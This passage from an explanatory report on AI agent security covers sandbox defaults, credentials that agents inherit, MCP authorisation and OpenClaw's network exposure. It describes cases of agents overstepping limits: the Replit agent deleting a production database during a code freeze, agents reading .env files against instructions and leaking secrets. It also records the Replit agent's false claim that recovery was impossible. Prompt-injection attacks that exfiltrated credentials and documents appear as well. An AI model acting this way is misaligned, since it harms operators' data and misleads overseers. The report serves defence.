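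The model can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode a person approves or rejects the request, and in auto mode the classifier does. In a session that bypasses permission checks, the command reruns without a prompt, so the model can leave the sandbox without approval. Operators can turn these retries off. For sessions without permission checks, Anthropic advises running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

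By contrast, Codex's sandbox is on by default when it runs on the operator's computer, according to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox limits writes to the workspace and blocks network access. Even inside the workspace, Codex cannot change Git's internal records or its own configuration folder. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo. OpenAI lets its own staff use only the read-only and workspace modes, not Full Access.

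Cloud agents can be isolated without the user having to switch isolation on. Claude Code's cloud sessions start inside a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with a default list of permitted network addresses. Codex's cloud version uses containers. It can use the network during setup to install the software the project needs, but the agent then works offline unless the operator has enabled access.

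| Product | Sandbox if the operator has chosen nothing | What the sandbox covers | Network inside by default | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off | Commands and file tools, with the browser optional | None | September 2026 |
| Claude Code, local | Off | Shell commands | Addresses need approval | October 2026 |
| Codex, local | On | Commands | None | June 2026 |
| Claude Code, cloud | On, in a virtual machine | The whole session | A default list of addresses | November 2026 |
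| Codex, cloud | On, in a container | The whole session | None after setup | June 2026 |

### How much isolation stops

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the agent software as the kernel, and tools as the system calls through which a user's programs request services. An operating system is supposed to stay secure even when a user chooses badly, because the kernel has more privilege than the user's programs and checks each request. In many agents like OpenClaw, one program handles the model's output, runs the tools and checks access to files, all at the same privilege level. A sandbox provides some of the missing separation. The analogy is weaker for memory, because a kernel can keep two programs' data apart, while the output of every tool ends up in the same text for the model.

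The researchers tested four agents with 16 attack scenarios. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored it to a clean state before every test, and used a kernel monitor to check whether the forbidden action actually happened. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Five of the scenarios tested sandboxing, for example with attempts to change the agent's own code or collect stored credentials.

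| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Sandboxing attacks that worked, out of 5 | All attacks that worked, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off, as by default | 5 | 16 |
| IronClaw | On for tools the agent calls directly | 1 | 7 |
| Nanobot | On, because the researchers enabled it | 0 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | On around the whole agent | 1 | 11 |

Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Nanobot achieved its perfect sandboxing result with its sandbox on, but most of its users will not have that setting because the sandbox is off by default. The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container with extra network controls. These additions reduced the number of successful sandboxing attacks from five to one. They did little against the other attacks,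 and all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and sessions still worked. A sandbox around an agent protects the host, but two people who share the agent remain exposed to each other. Pirch and colleagues did not test OpenClaw with its own sandbox on.

*How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes failures in real products. In an internal exercise that February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped it. Claude Code's sandbox would have limited network access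 if the employee had turned it on, but even when on, it leaves credential files readable by default.

Another failure involved Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could contact Anthropic's service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account through that approved connection, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic's engineers now treat each approved address as permission to use everything the service at that address offers, and they changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

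In both cases data left the computer, so the engineers advise limiting the agent's environment before trying to influence the model's behaviour. They also found that the proxy they had written themselves failed, while established components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up. In July 2026, researchers also reported weaknesses in coding-agent sandboxes.

The same account recommends stronger isolation for users who are less able to judge what an agent is doing, so Cowork's office users always get the virtual machine. OpenClaw fits this advice poorly because its audience is much like Cowork's, but by default OpenClaw starts with neither a virtual machine nor a prompt.

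### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage", but it does not give the number of users, the period or a breakdown by type of work. The reduction is partly a result of the design, because Claude Code can approve commands automatically when they run inside the sandbox. The figure does not measure how many attacks sandboxing stopped.

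Even so, the reduction could be large. An operator who gets 50 prompts a day would get eight, and the time needed to read them properly would fall from 35 hours a year to under six. The remaining prompts would also be more informative, since most would concern commands that reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic's usage data shows that people approved about 93% of the prompts they received, which suggests that most prompts took up attention without changing what happened.

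### Why makers leave isolation off

Part of the reason is that sandboxes can take work to install. As of April 2026, OpenClaw's standard sandbox needed Docker, a container program, and the operator had to run a script to build the container image. Claude Code's sandbox needs nothing extra on macOS, but on Linux the operator must install two packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, may also have to add a security profile.

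Ordinary jobs start to fail once the sandbox is on. In OpenClaw's container, the agent cannot install software packages because it has no network access, no write access to the system folders and no administrator rights. To allow installation, the operator has to loosen all three restrictions or build a custom image. The standard image also lacks Node, which some skills need to run JavaScript, and the operator has to pass any access keys into the container separately. A newcomer may find that the agent can no longer do something it could do before, and the quickest fix is to turn the sandbox off again.

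Anthropic lists similar problems for Claude Code. Docker and most database connections do not work inside the sandbox. On macOS, connections to code repositories over SSH fail, and some common cloud tools may fail too. Operators can exempt particular commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the operator's full access.

Makers also have to build isolation separately for each operating system. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, and according to Pirch and colleagues, it is off by default because the developers wanted the same setup to work on Windows and macOS. In September 2025 Codex had no Windows sandbox either. Its Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give it full access, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI then built a sandbox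 and later redesigned it. The newer version creates separate Windows accounts for the agent's commands and controls their network access with firewall rules, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

Virtual machines bring other difficulties. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Companies also complained that the isolation prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside the machine.

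Speed is a weaker reason to leave sandboxing off. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents and tests a Linux sandbox for agents' commands, built from operating-system rules. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in this sandbox, roughly 5 more than without one, while Docker took about 44 times as long. The paper gives typical startup times of around 30 milliseconds for tools like bubblewrap, 100 for a lightweight virtual machine and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. If an agent ran 200 commands and started a new sandbox for each, the delay would total about a minute with Docker, six seconds with bubblewrap and just over one second with Sandlock. OpenClaw avoids most of this delay by keeping one container per agent.

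In the same tests, a database ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, but reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. Wang and Zheng, who tested their own tool on one workstation, describe the evaluation as preliminary. They still recommend lightweight virtual machines when mutually hostile users share a computer. Sandlock also needs a recent Linux kernel and does not run on an older one, even with weaker rules.

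Codex ships with isolation on, which shows that a maker can do the compatibility work. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenClaw, because a coding agent can do most of its job in one project folder, while a personal assistant may need mail, calendars and files from all over the computer. A sandbox that opened all of those would protect much less. This difference doesn't apply to Claude Code, which does the same kind of work as Codex. Its default protection is the classifier in auto mode. Anthropic estimated in May that the classifier missed about 17% of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. In the same account, the engineers describe auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

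## Credentials the agent inherits from its operator

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach on the operator's computer, but an agent can do much of its damage elsewhere. A password, key or token works on any machine that can contact the service, so a command that changes nothing on a laptop can still delete everything in a company's cloud storage. An agent usually inherits these credentials from the account it runs under, and operators rarely supply them directly.

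Convenience is again the main reason agents inherit credentials, because an agent that already has every login is useful within minutes. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they act flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

### Where the credentials come from

If a developer starts an agent from a terminal that has access keys in its environment variables, the agent and the commands it runs inherit those keys. The Twelve-Factor App, a popular set of rules for web software, recommends keeping configuration in the environment, and developers usually load it from a file called .env on their own computers. A post on the blog eve.gd (2026) reports that Claude, running in the Cursor editor, read a developer's .env file despite a rule against it in the developer's instruction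 file.

Other credentials are in the home folder, where command-line tools keep SSH keys, cloud logins and tokens for publishing software. Any program the user starts can usually read them. Docker describes malware that exploited this access by looking for a coding agent already installed and signed in, then using it to search for secrets.

The system keychain gives better protection because the operating system encrypts the entries and may prompt the user before an unfamiliar program reads one. But tools such as Git can fetch their own logins from the keychain without a prompt, so an agent that runs Git can use a login without seeing the password. An agent doesn't need the password for an open browser session either, because the website gives the browser a cookie at login that replaces the password until the session ends. An agent that controls the operator's usual browser is therefore logged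 in wherever the operator is.

Command-line tools and online services also store tokens. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. When the agent needed details of the company's Amazon cloud environment, it used the login the engineer had already set up for the command line. The anecdote comes from HYPR, a security company with a product for agents, but the mechanism is ordinary. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) covers a report by another vendor, Nudge Security, on agents that employees build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents also often run on the employee's credentials, and they escape security controls that monitor devices and identities.

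An agent's settings files can end up containing secrets. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "Don't ask again", the program saves the command in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contains a password, the file does too, and a developer who publishes the project may publish the file with it. The security company Apiiro searched public projects on GitHub for such files. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that it found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 in project histories, shared settings and chat transcripts. The exact totals are uncertain because InfoQ's figures add up to 2,282, not 2,539, and The Hacker News gives 1,122 as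 the number of copies of the file, not the number of secrets. Neither count shows what share of Claude Code users leaked anything.

Developers also put secrets into agent files by hand. Radware's *The New .env* reports working passwords or keys in the instruction files of hundreds of public projects. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, reports that 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code's help contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The company warns against blaming the tool for the difference, which could reflect who uses Claude Code and what they use it for.

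### One developer's laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code and push the fix to the company's repository. The agent runs on the host and can control the developer's browser.

| Credential | Where it is | What it opens | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test database password | .env file in the project | Invented orders for testing | Yes |
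| Payment service key | Environment variable | Charges and refunds in the live shop | No |
| SSH key | Home folder | The shop's web servers | No |
| Cloud login | Home folder | Company storage, backups and servers | No |
| Publishing token | Home folder | New releases of the company's shared code | No |
| Code-hosting login | System keychain | Every repository the developer can change | For one repository |
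| Logged-in sessions | Browser | Mail, payslips and the staff directory | No |
| Calendar token | The agent's calendar connection | The developer's appointments | No |
| Old database password | The agent's settings file | Live customer records | No |

The task needed one of the nine credentials and a small part of another. The developer probably had a good reason to set up each one, for different jobs over several years, but the agent has all nine for every job. A sandbox that hid the home folder and the environment variables would block access to four of them. The agent could still read the .env file and its own settings file, because both are in the project folder where it has to work.

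An agent can expose a secret even when it completes its task correctly, because it sends what it reads to the model's provider. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, cites a researcher who put a fake key and a fake database password in a .env file, then found both unredacted in the traffic from xAI's Grok Build agent.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, is the classic account of how ambient authority goes wrong. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

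Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It kept these in the system folder where it was installed, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that folder, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

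Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a fault in each. The compiler could block writes outside the customer's folder, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block writes to the system folder, but some people were entitled to write there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then a programmer would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

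According to Hardy, the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It gets one set of rights from the customer who runs it and another from its licence, and it cannot specify which set the operating system should apply. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two sets, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

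Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, attribute the failure to "too much ambient authority" but say the compiler's job includes updating the billing file. In Hardy's account, the compiler had no need to use that file and could write to it only because the licence covered a whole folder. Hardy's version is closer to the laptop example, where the agent can use the payment key although its job doesn't involve payments.

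### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An agent that follows a planted instruction fails in much the same way, because the mail server and the operating system check only the operator's rights, not where the instruction came from. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) draws this parallel and recommends capabilities for agents too.

Capabilities would have solved the problem at Tymshare because the compiler used separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such separation, so if it treats a line in an invoice as its operator's instruction, it will use the operator's capability to carry out the attacker's request.

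Another difference is that the Tymshare customer had an account and had started the compiler, whereas the sender of an invoice has no account on the operator's computer and never starts the agent. An agent can also misuse a credential without any outsider being involved, by misjudging its task.

For capabilities to work with agents, something other than the model has to decide which ones to grant, preferably before the model reads any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that starts from a prediction of the access a task will need, made before any repository text or tool output is available. Ordinary program code checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on access for the whole task, and any sub-agents receive their rights from within that limit. Because the prediction is made before anyone has looked at the code, it may leave out access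 the task turns out to need.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of several common toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All let a developer choose which tools the model can request, but by default none checks whether the operator permits a specific request with the values the model has supplied. If the agent has a refund tool, the toolkit will run it with whatever amount and recipient the model chooses.

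In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account was not on the operator's list. It also refused 48 disguised requests in a fixed test and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that adjusted its approach over 40 rounds. An earlier version had accepted an amount that was not a number, which shows how easy it is to get such a check wrong. The results are good but narrow, since they cover one author's tool and one adaptive attacker. A list of approved accounts also works better for payouts than for an assistant that has to write to new people every day.

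### MCP servers that act with their own rights

Tymshare's compiler served many customers using rights that they did not have, and an MCP server can do the same. For example, a company might connect an MCP server to its personnel system through a single service account (an account for a program instead of a person) that can read every record. When an intern asks an agent how many days of leave they have left, the server uses this account to look up the answer. If the intern then asks for the directors' salaries, the server uses the same account, so the personnel system returns them. The intern has no password for those records but has, in effect, all the server's rights.

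Microsoft found servers of this kind through its cloud security product. Some gave callers access to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports authorisation but does not require servers to use it. One supported method is OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without revealing a password. Microsoft classes 15% of remote MCP servers as severely insecure, a figure that covers servers that let callers in without a login. Microsoft gives no sample size, and the figure excludes servers that require a login but then use their own rights for every caller. Such servers could be much more common.

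Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes how an agent that serves a whole company can give employees access they don't have themselves. A developer who cannot open a repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and so can an attacker who takes over any employee's account. Goel's remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which passes the caller's own rights to the next system so that it can refuse requests the caller isn't allowed to make. The company then needs infrastructure to issue and manage these tokens, and some automated work stops because the person who started it lacks a permission that the agent's service account had.

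### What happened in tests and in practice

Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1 that had tools for files, shell commands, web requests and automated pipelines. The agent worked through four invented scenarios, ten times each without protection and ten times each with a simple defence. In the scenario where the environment variables contained secrets, the agent exposed them in all ten unprotected runs. After Goel cleaned the environment, it exposed none and still completed the task every time.

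Defending against planted instructions was much harder. Filtering the content the agent read reduced unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten. In another scenario, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs when the file tools would have been enough. Giving the agent fewer tools stopped this, but completed tasks fell from seven to six.

With only ten runs, finding no leaks is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true leak rate of up to about 26%. Goel used one model and intended the scenarios to illustrate the risks, not to estimate how common they are. The environment result is still persuasive because the remedy is simple and an agent cannot leak a secret that is not there. The result is less informative about jobs that need a key.

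A leak in November 2026 appears to have followed the same pattern outside a laboratory. In the TechRadar article *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked secrets, including live production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions. TechRadar tagged the article with AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer, which suggests that the account came from a vendor. It is therefore weak evidence of how often such leaks happen. The sequence is still believable, since a person who cannot find a setting might also print every variable to look for it.

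The best-known case of an agent misusing its access involved no attacker either. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the apps people build with it. Lemkin had called a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

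The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo, but the deleted data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack treats the affair as mostly a social media storm and criticises Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback.

The lasting damage was small, but a serious design flaw caused it. heise online reports that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. The access that let the agent test the app therefore also let it delete the live data, and the code freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Over the following weekend, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) adds that the company improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode for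 the agent. With separate databases, an agent that makes the same mistake during development deletes a test copy. This protects users by default, but not when they ask the agent to work on the production database itself.

### Separate accounts, short-lived tokens and brokers

An operator can give the agent its own accounts, with access only to what its work requires. The logs then show whether a person or the agent took an action. In the HYPR anecdote, Amazon's records would presumably have shown only the engineer. But someone has to create each account, share the right folders and repositories with it, and remove access when the work changes. Separate accounts suit a coding agent better than a personal assistant, because the assistant's new mailbox would not contain the operator's mail. The operator would have to forward messages or delegate access to the old mailbox.

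Tokens can limit both what the agent may do and for how long. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed. This advice does not by itself ensure that the agent later gives up the extra access. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that a system can check every use correctly and still leave an agent with rights it no longer needs.

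A token that expires stops working without anyone having to remember to revoke it. A stolen ten-minute token soon becomes useless, whereas a key forgotten in a settings file may work for years. Expiry gives little protection while an attacker is influencing the agent, because ten minutes is long enough to delete a mailbox. It also complicates long jobs. An agent that works overnight has to renew its token many times, so some other program must hold a longer-lived credential.

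A broker is a program that stores a credential and attaches it to the agent's requests. The agent receives the result but never the credential, so the credential cannot end up in a transcript, a settings file or the model provider's records. A broker might well have prevented the leak that Udinmwen reports. But it would not stop an agent from sending a harmful email through a connection that allows email, and it puts many valuable credentials in one place.

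OpenClaw's documentation describes an optional design, called cloud workers, that combines short-lived tokens with a broker. Each coding session runs on a temporary cloud machine. For each piece of work, the software issues new credentials that last ten minutes and stores them only in hashed form, so someone who copies the stored version cannot use it to log in. The worker has no standing credentials for the model, GitHub or a cloud provider. It can make only a fixed list of requests to the gateway, which forwards its prompts to the model and keeps the permanent transcript.

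An attacker who takes over a worker therefore gets far less than one who takes over the developer's laptop. But the gateway still holds the operator's long-lived credentials, so anyone who compromises it bypasses this protection. Operators also have to set up cloud workers themselves. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway host, which also holds those credentials.

### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient permission

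Even a short-lived token needs a scope, which is a named permission that opens a set of methods, such as listing or deleting messages. Choosing a scope can be hard because several may authorise the same method. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods each have more than one scope that can authorise them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research, automates the choice for agents that use online services such as Gmail and Slack. It starts from the OAuth scopes that each service already publishes.

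In MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of its intended calls. MiniScope then selects scopes so that at least one of them authorises each planned call, while minimising the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes. Here, cost(v) is based on the number of methods that scope v opens, and x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it does not.

For example, a plan might have two calls. Scope A authorises the first and opens 3 methods, scope B authorises the second and opens 8, and scope C authorises both and opens 10. MiniScope selects C because 10 is less than 3 + 8. But if A and B share two methods, together they open only 9, one fewer than C. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another cost model, which could correct this. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that they do not discuss whether the best solution is unique.

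The user can then approve the scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. MiniScope gives the agent a session token, checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only after the check. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user to approve full mailbox access, which the user can refuse.

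The tests covered ten real services and used requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent needed. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best solution in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. For tasks across several services, GPT-5 gave access to 12% more methods than MiniScope did, and Qwen 3, an open model, gave access to more than twice as many as MiniScope. These results count against letting a model set its own limits, as does another study, cited in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted ones it did not.

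MiniScope cannot stop misuse within an approved scope. If the user has allowed the agent to send mail, a planted instruction can change the recipient and MiniScope will let the message through. The system also depends on how the user answers permission prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At 50 requests a day, that would be 9 to 30 prompts a day, enough to bring back the fatigue that led makers to remove prompts.

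Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered for common services in late 2025, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that opened 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although the interface only let users read it. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional permission to change and delete files, which its advertised functions did not require. OpenAI and Anthropic could remove the extra permissions by requesting narrower scopes when a user connects an account, without adding any prompts.

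## Control panels and tools reachable over the network without a login

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do for whoever is instructing it. Normally the instructions come from the operator, or from an outsider whose text has fooled the model. But many agent products also accept requests over a network, so a stranger who can reach the product's port and get past any login can instruct the agent directly, without prompt injection. How easy this is depends mostly on which address the software listens on by default and whether it requires a login.

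### How a private service becomes public

A program that accepts network connections listens on an address and a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the same machine. OpenClaw's gateway uses one port, 18789, for everything, including the web page where the operator controls the agent, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. That page opens only on the same machine if the gateway listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, but 0.0.0.0 makes the gateway listen on every network interface, including any wired and wireless connections.

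Who can reach a service that listens on every interface depends on the network. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so only other devices in the house can reach a laptop there. In a café, everyone on the wireless network might be able to reach it. A rented cloud server usually has its own public address, so the same setting can expose the control page to anyone on the internet.

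Containers complicate this because each one has a loopback separate from the host's. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent runs the gateway in a Docker container, where it listens on 127.0.0.1. Only programs in that container can connect, so the operator's browser on the same laptop can't. To fix this, the operator has to let the gateway listen on all the container's interfaces and have Docker publish the port, which means forwarding connections from a port on the host to the container. Docker publishes the port on all the host's interfaces unless the operator specifies an address, so other machines on the local network may be able to reach the gateway too.

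A firewall may not protect a gateway running in Docker. OpenClaw warns that traffic to a published port passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so firewall rules written for ordinary programs may never apply to it. An operator could block everything except remote login, check that the rules are correct, and still have a gateway that anyone can reach.

A reverse proxy can make remote visitors look local. It receives outside connections and passes them to a service behind it, and operators often use one to add encryption or a domain name. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, it connects over loopback, so every visitor appears to come from 127.0.0.1. A gateway that trusts local connections then trusts these visitors as if they were the operator.

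In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security ratings company Bitsight, Cruz lists a local proxy as one of the two most common ways operators got around OpenClaw's restrictions on remote access, and warns that it can leave an installation completely open. The same mistake appeared in one of OpenClaw's own messaging connections. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the code that received messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, treated any request from loopback as already authenticated. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, outsiders could therefore send messages to the agent without the password.

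OpenClaw's maintainers closed this gap in steps. From the end of January 2026, the gateway treated a loopback connection as remote if the visitor had used a non-local host name, unless the connection came with trusted proxy information. By September, a gateway with a token or password rejected connections through a proxy on the same machine until the operator had listed that proxy as trusted. The stricter check breaks some setups that used to work, but the operator notices immediately.

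### Did OpenClaw listen on all interfaces by default?

On 9 February 2026, the security ratings company SecurityScorecard published a report on OpenClaw installations it had found on the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) relayed SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces "out of the box". Three days later, Constantinescu (2026), writing for the antivirus company Bitdefender in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, repeated the claim and called such a default "fundamentally flawed". OpenClaw's documentation, however, gave the default as loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine.

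The claim was wrong for an ordinary installation but right for one common Docker setup. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) compares the report with the code of version 2026.2.6-3, which was current when the report came out. That version listened on loopback unless the operator chose another address. But the project's file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a configuration file, set the gateway to "lan", OpenClaw's name for all interfaces. The analysis defends the project at nearly every point, which makes its concession about Docker somewhat more credible. It is less reliable on other defaults. It states that commands needed a person's approval by default, which does not fit the warning about the sandbox setting in OpenClaw's February documentation.

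Other evidence from the time supports loopback as the default for ordinary installations. In January, the project's introductory page, still under the name Clawdbot, showed the gateway at 127.0.0.1. The scanning company Censys gives the same default in its own report, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, as does a GitLab advisory covering versions up to 2026.2.9. Cruz adds that the setup program asked users to choose between loopback, all interfaces and Tailscale, a service that connects a person's devices over a private network. If a copy of OpenClaw installed directly on a computer listened on all interfaces, the user had therefore probably chosen that option during setup.

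The container defaults were less consistent. By March, the maintainers were warning users that the Docker image, when started without the Compose file, listened on loopback inside the container, so connections through a published port could not reach it (OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat (#28001)*). The project's Docker setup script set it to listen on all interfaces so that a browser on the host could open the control page, and still did so in September, according to OpenClaw.

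Sometime in the spring, the software also began using a different address when it detected that it was running in a container. A May test version extended this detection to machines at the cloud host Fly, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). A copy of OpenClaw's *Network exposure* from 8 September still gives loopback as the default with no exception, while the copy from 25 October limits this to "regular hosts" and gives 0.0.0.0 for detected containers.

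| How the operator installed OpenClaw | Listening address if the operator chose nothing | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on a computer | Loopback | February 2026 | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* |
| Directly on a computer | Loopback | October 2026 | OpenClaw |
| Docker Compose file | All interfaces | February 2026 | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* |
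| Docker setup script | All interfaces | September 2026 | OpenClaw |
| Docker image without the Compose file | Loopback | March 2026 | OpenClaw |
| Any container that the software detects, with the setting left out | All interfaces | October 2026 | OpenClaw |

In a container, "all interfaces" means all the container's interfaces. The image alone does not publish a port on the host, so in October the gateway might be open only to other containers on the same internal network. The Compose setup is riskier because operators use it with a published port.

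The exposed installations were mostly on rented servers, where Docker is a popular way to run software. SecurityScorecard found 45% of them at Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% at DigitalOcean. The scanning companies did not report how many ran in containers, so it is unclear whether the Compose default caused a large part of the exposure or most of it came from operators who chose "lan" from the menu. Cruz favours the second explanation. Many online guides recommended a cloud server to beginners, but a server in a data centre has no screen, so a control page that only the server itself can open is of little use without a tunnel or a private network.

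### When the gateway began to insist on a login

As of October 2026, OpenClaw's gateway will not start on any address other than loopback unless the operator has configured authentication. Before 26 January 2026, the check blocked startup only if the authentication mode resolved to "none", so a gateway set to use a token but with no token stored could presumably still start. A change that day blocked startup whenever the gateway had neither a token nor a password. Four days later, version 2026.1.29 removed the "none" mode and made authentication fail closed by default (OpenClaw, 2026).

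From then on, no route in the table produced a gateway that was, by default, reachable over the network without a login. The news reports left this out, though it matters more than the dispute over addresses. A Docker user in February got a gateway that listened on all interfaces but required a token.

The "none" mode had returned by March as an explicit choice for trusted setups on loopback, though the setup program deliberately did not offer it. An operator who combined that mode with a reverse proxy on the same machine could in principle recreate the open gateway that the January release was meant to prevent. OpenClaw's later proxy rules cover this case by requiring a gateway with authentication off to reject connections that carry proxy information and come from an address the operator has not listed.

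None of this protects people who never updated. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 39.5% of the control pages were named Clawdbot and 38.5% Moltbot, so 78% came from versions older than the January release. The Moltbot share is surprisingly high, because the project used that name for only three days. Cruz also saw Moltbot installations still increasing in February and could not explain it. A hosting company's installation template, fixed to a version from that week, would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the template's author determined which defaults those operators got, and OpenClaw's maintainers could not change them with a new release.

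Cruz found that the gateway's login accepted the single letter "a" as a token. By September it refused blank tokens and the sample values printed in its documentation, and an audit command warned about tokens shorter than 24 characters, although they apparently still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2026.2.2, and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. If a visitor supplied any token when connecting, the gateway skipped its check of the visitor's device without first testing whether the token was valid.

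The device check is part of a second protection called pairing, in which the operator approves each new browser once. It shows how a strict default can fail in practice. In February, an operator who set the gateway to "lan" and opened the control page from another computer got an error, because browsers would not create a device identity over an unencrypted connection. The message recommended encryption or a local connection, then named a setting for continuing without either. According to Cruz, turning on that setting was the other common workaround and was much easier than setting up a proxy.

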